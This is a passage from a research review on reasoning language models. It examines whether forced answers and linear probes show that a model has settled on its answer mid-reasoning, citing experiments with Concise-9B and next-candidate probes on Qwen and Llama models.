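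Calling an answer "fixed" is also a judgement made in hindsight, because a provisional answer can look the same when the model is stopped. When Lorup stopped the original model after three forced answers in a row agreed, accuracy on the hard problems fell by 9.2 points. Vitenko found that models still corrected answers after four forced answers had agreed.

Even an answer counted as final could change with more reasoning. Lorup limited reasoning to 32,000 tokens and forced an answer when a trace reached that limit, which happened on 213 of the hard problems. Continuing those traces to 80,000 tokens produced 32 more correct answers.

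In Lorup's training experiment, much of the reasoning after an answer became fixed was unnecessary on average, but not always. Lorup created Concise-9B by fine-tuning the model mainly on its shortest correct traces. Across 8,983 problems, Concise-9B used about two-thirds as many tokens as the original, with almost the same accuracy. On the two sets where Lorup could compare the traces, 86% of the saved reasoning tokens came from after the answer was fixed. With the longer limit, however, Concise-9B solved 25 fewer of the hard problems, mostly because it did worse in competition mathematics.

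None of this requires a held answer, and neither does the similar tail of unchanged answers that Datta and colleagues interpreted as explanation after a decision.

### Probes that read the next candidate

Probes can also be misleading, because they may detect the next word the model will write instead of a settled decision. A trace often mentions several possible answers, and just before the model writes one, its hidden state has to contain the information needed to write it.

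Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this at positions where the next candidate was not the final answer. Suppose a trace is about to write "Could it be Anna?" but will conclude that it is Ben. At the token before "Anna", they trained one probe to predict the next name and another of the same kind to predict the final answer.

Their main test used an artificial reasoning task and only traces that ended correctly. In 353 traces from Qwen3.5-4B, the probe for the next candidate was right 96.6% of the time, compared with 23.4% for guessing among the wrong candidates. At the same positions, the probe for the final answer was right 22.1% of the time, barely above the 18.6% for guessing. Results for Llama 3.1 8B were similar, at 86.7% for the next candidate and 24.0% for the final answer.

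The final answer became readable only when the model was about to write it. The probe was right 18.2% of the time sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, 39.3% at four tokens and 85.7% at one token. The early Qwen1.5 probes similarly stayed near chance until the chain had calculated the answer.

Han and colleagues report a counterexample to their main result, and they do not claim that models never hold answers. When Qwen3-8B answered MMLU questions in thinking mode, their probes could read both the next candidate and the final answer, but the signal for the final answer was much stronger. This test used an attention probe over the whole prefix, similar to Boppana and colleagues' probe. The model, task, positions and probe all differed from the main test, and an attempt at a matched comparison failed because one of the probes did not train reliably. So we don't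 know which difference reversed the result.

The counterexample weakens the objection to the MMLU-Redux results for DeepSeek-R1 but does not rule it out. The objection is even weaker against Cox and colleagues' results, because their probe read the model's state right after "Let's think step by step:", when the next words would normally begin an argument rather than state the answer.

A probe for the final answer is harder to interpret near the end of a trace, where the next candidate the model names is usually its final answer. A probe that succeeds there could be detecting either one. The same may be true of a forced answer. If the experimenter cuts a trace just before the model writes "Could it be Anna?", the model's internal state already favours "Anna" as the next name, and the suffix prompts it for a name. Han and colleagues did not force answers at these positions, which would test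 this directly. If the models answered "Anna" much more often there than a few sentences earlier, the forced answers would reflect the name the model was about to mention.
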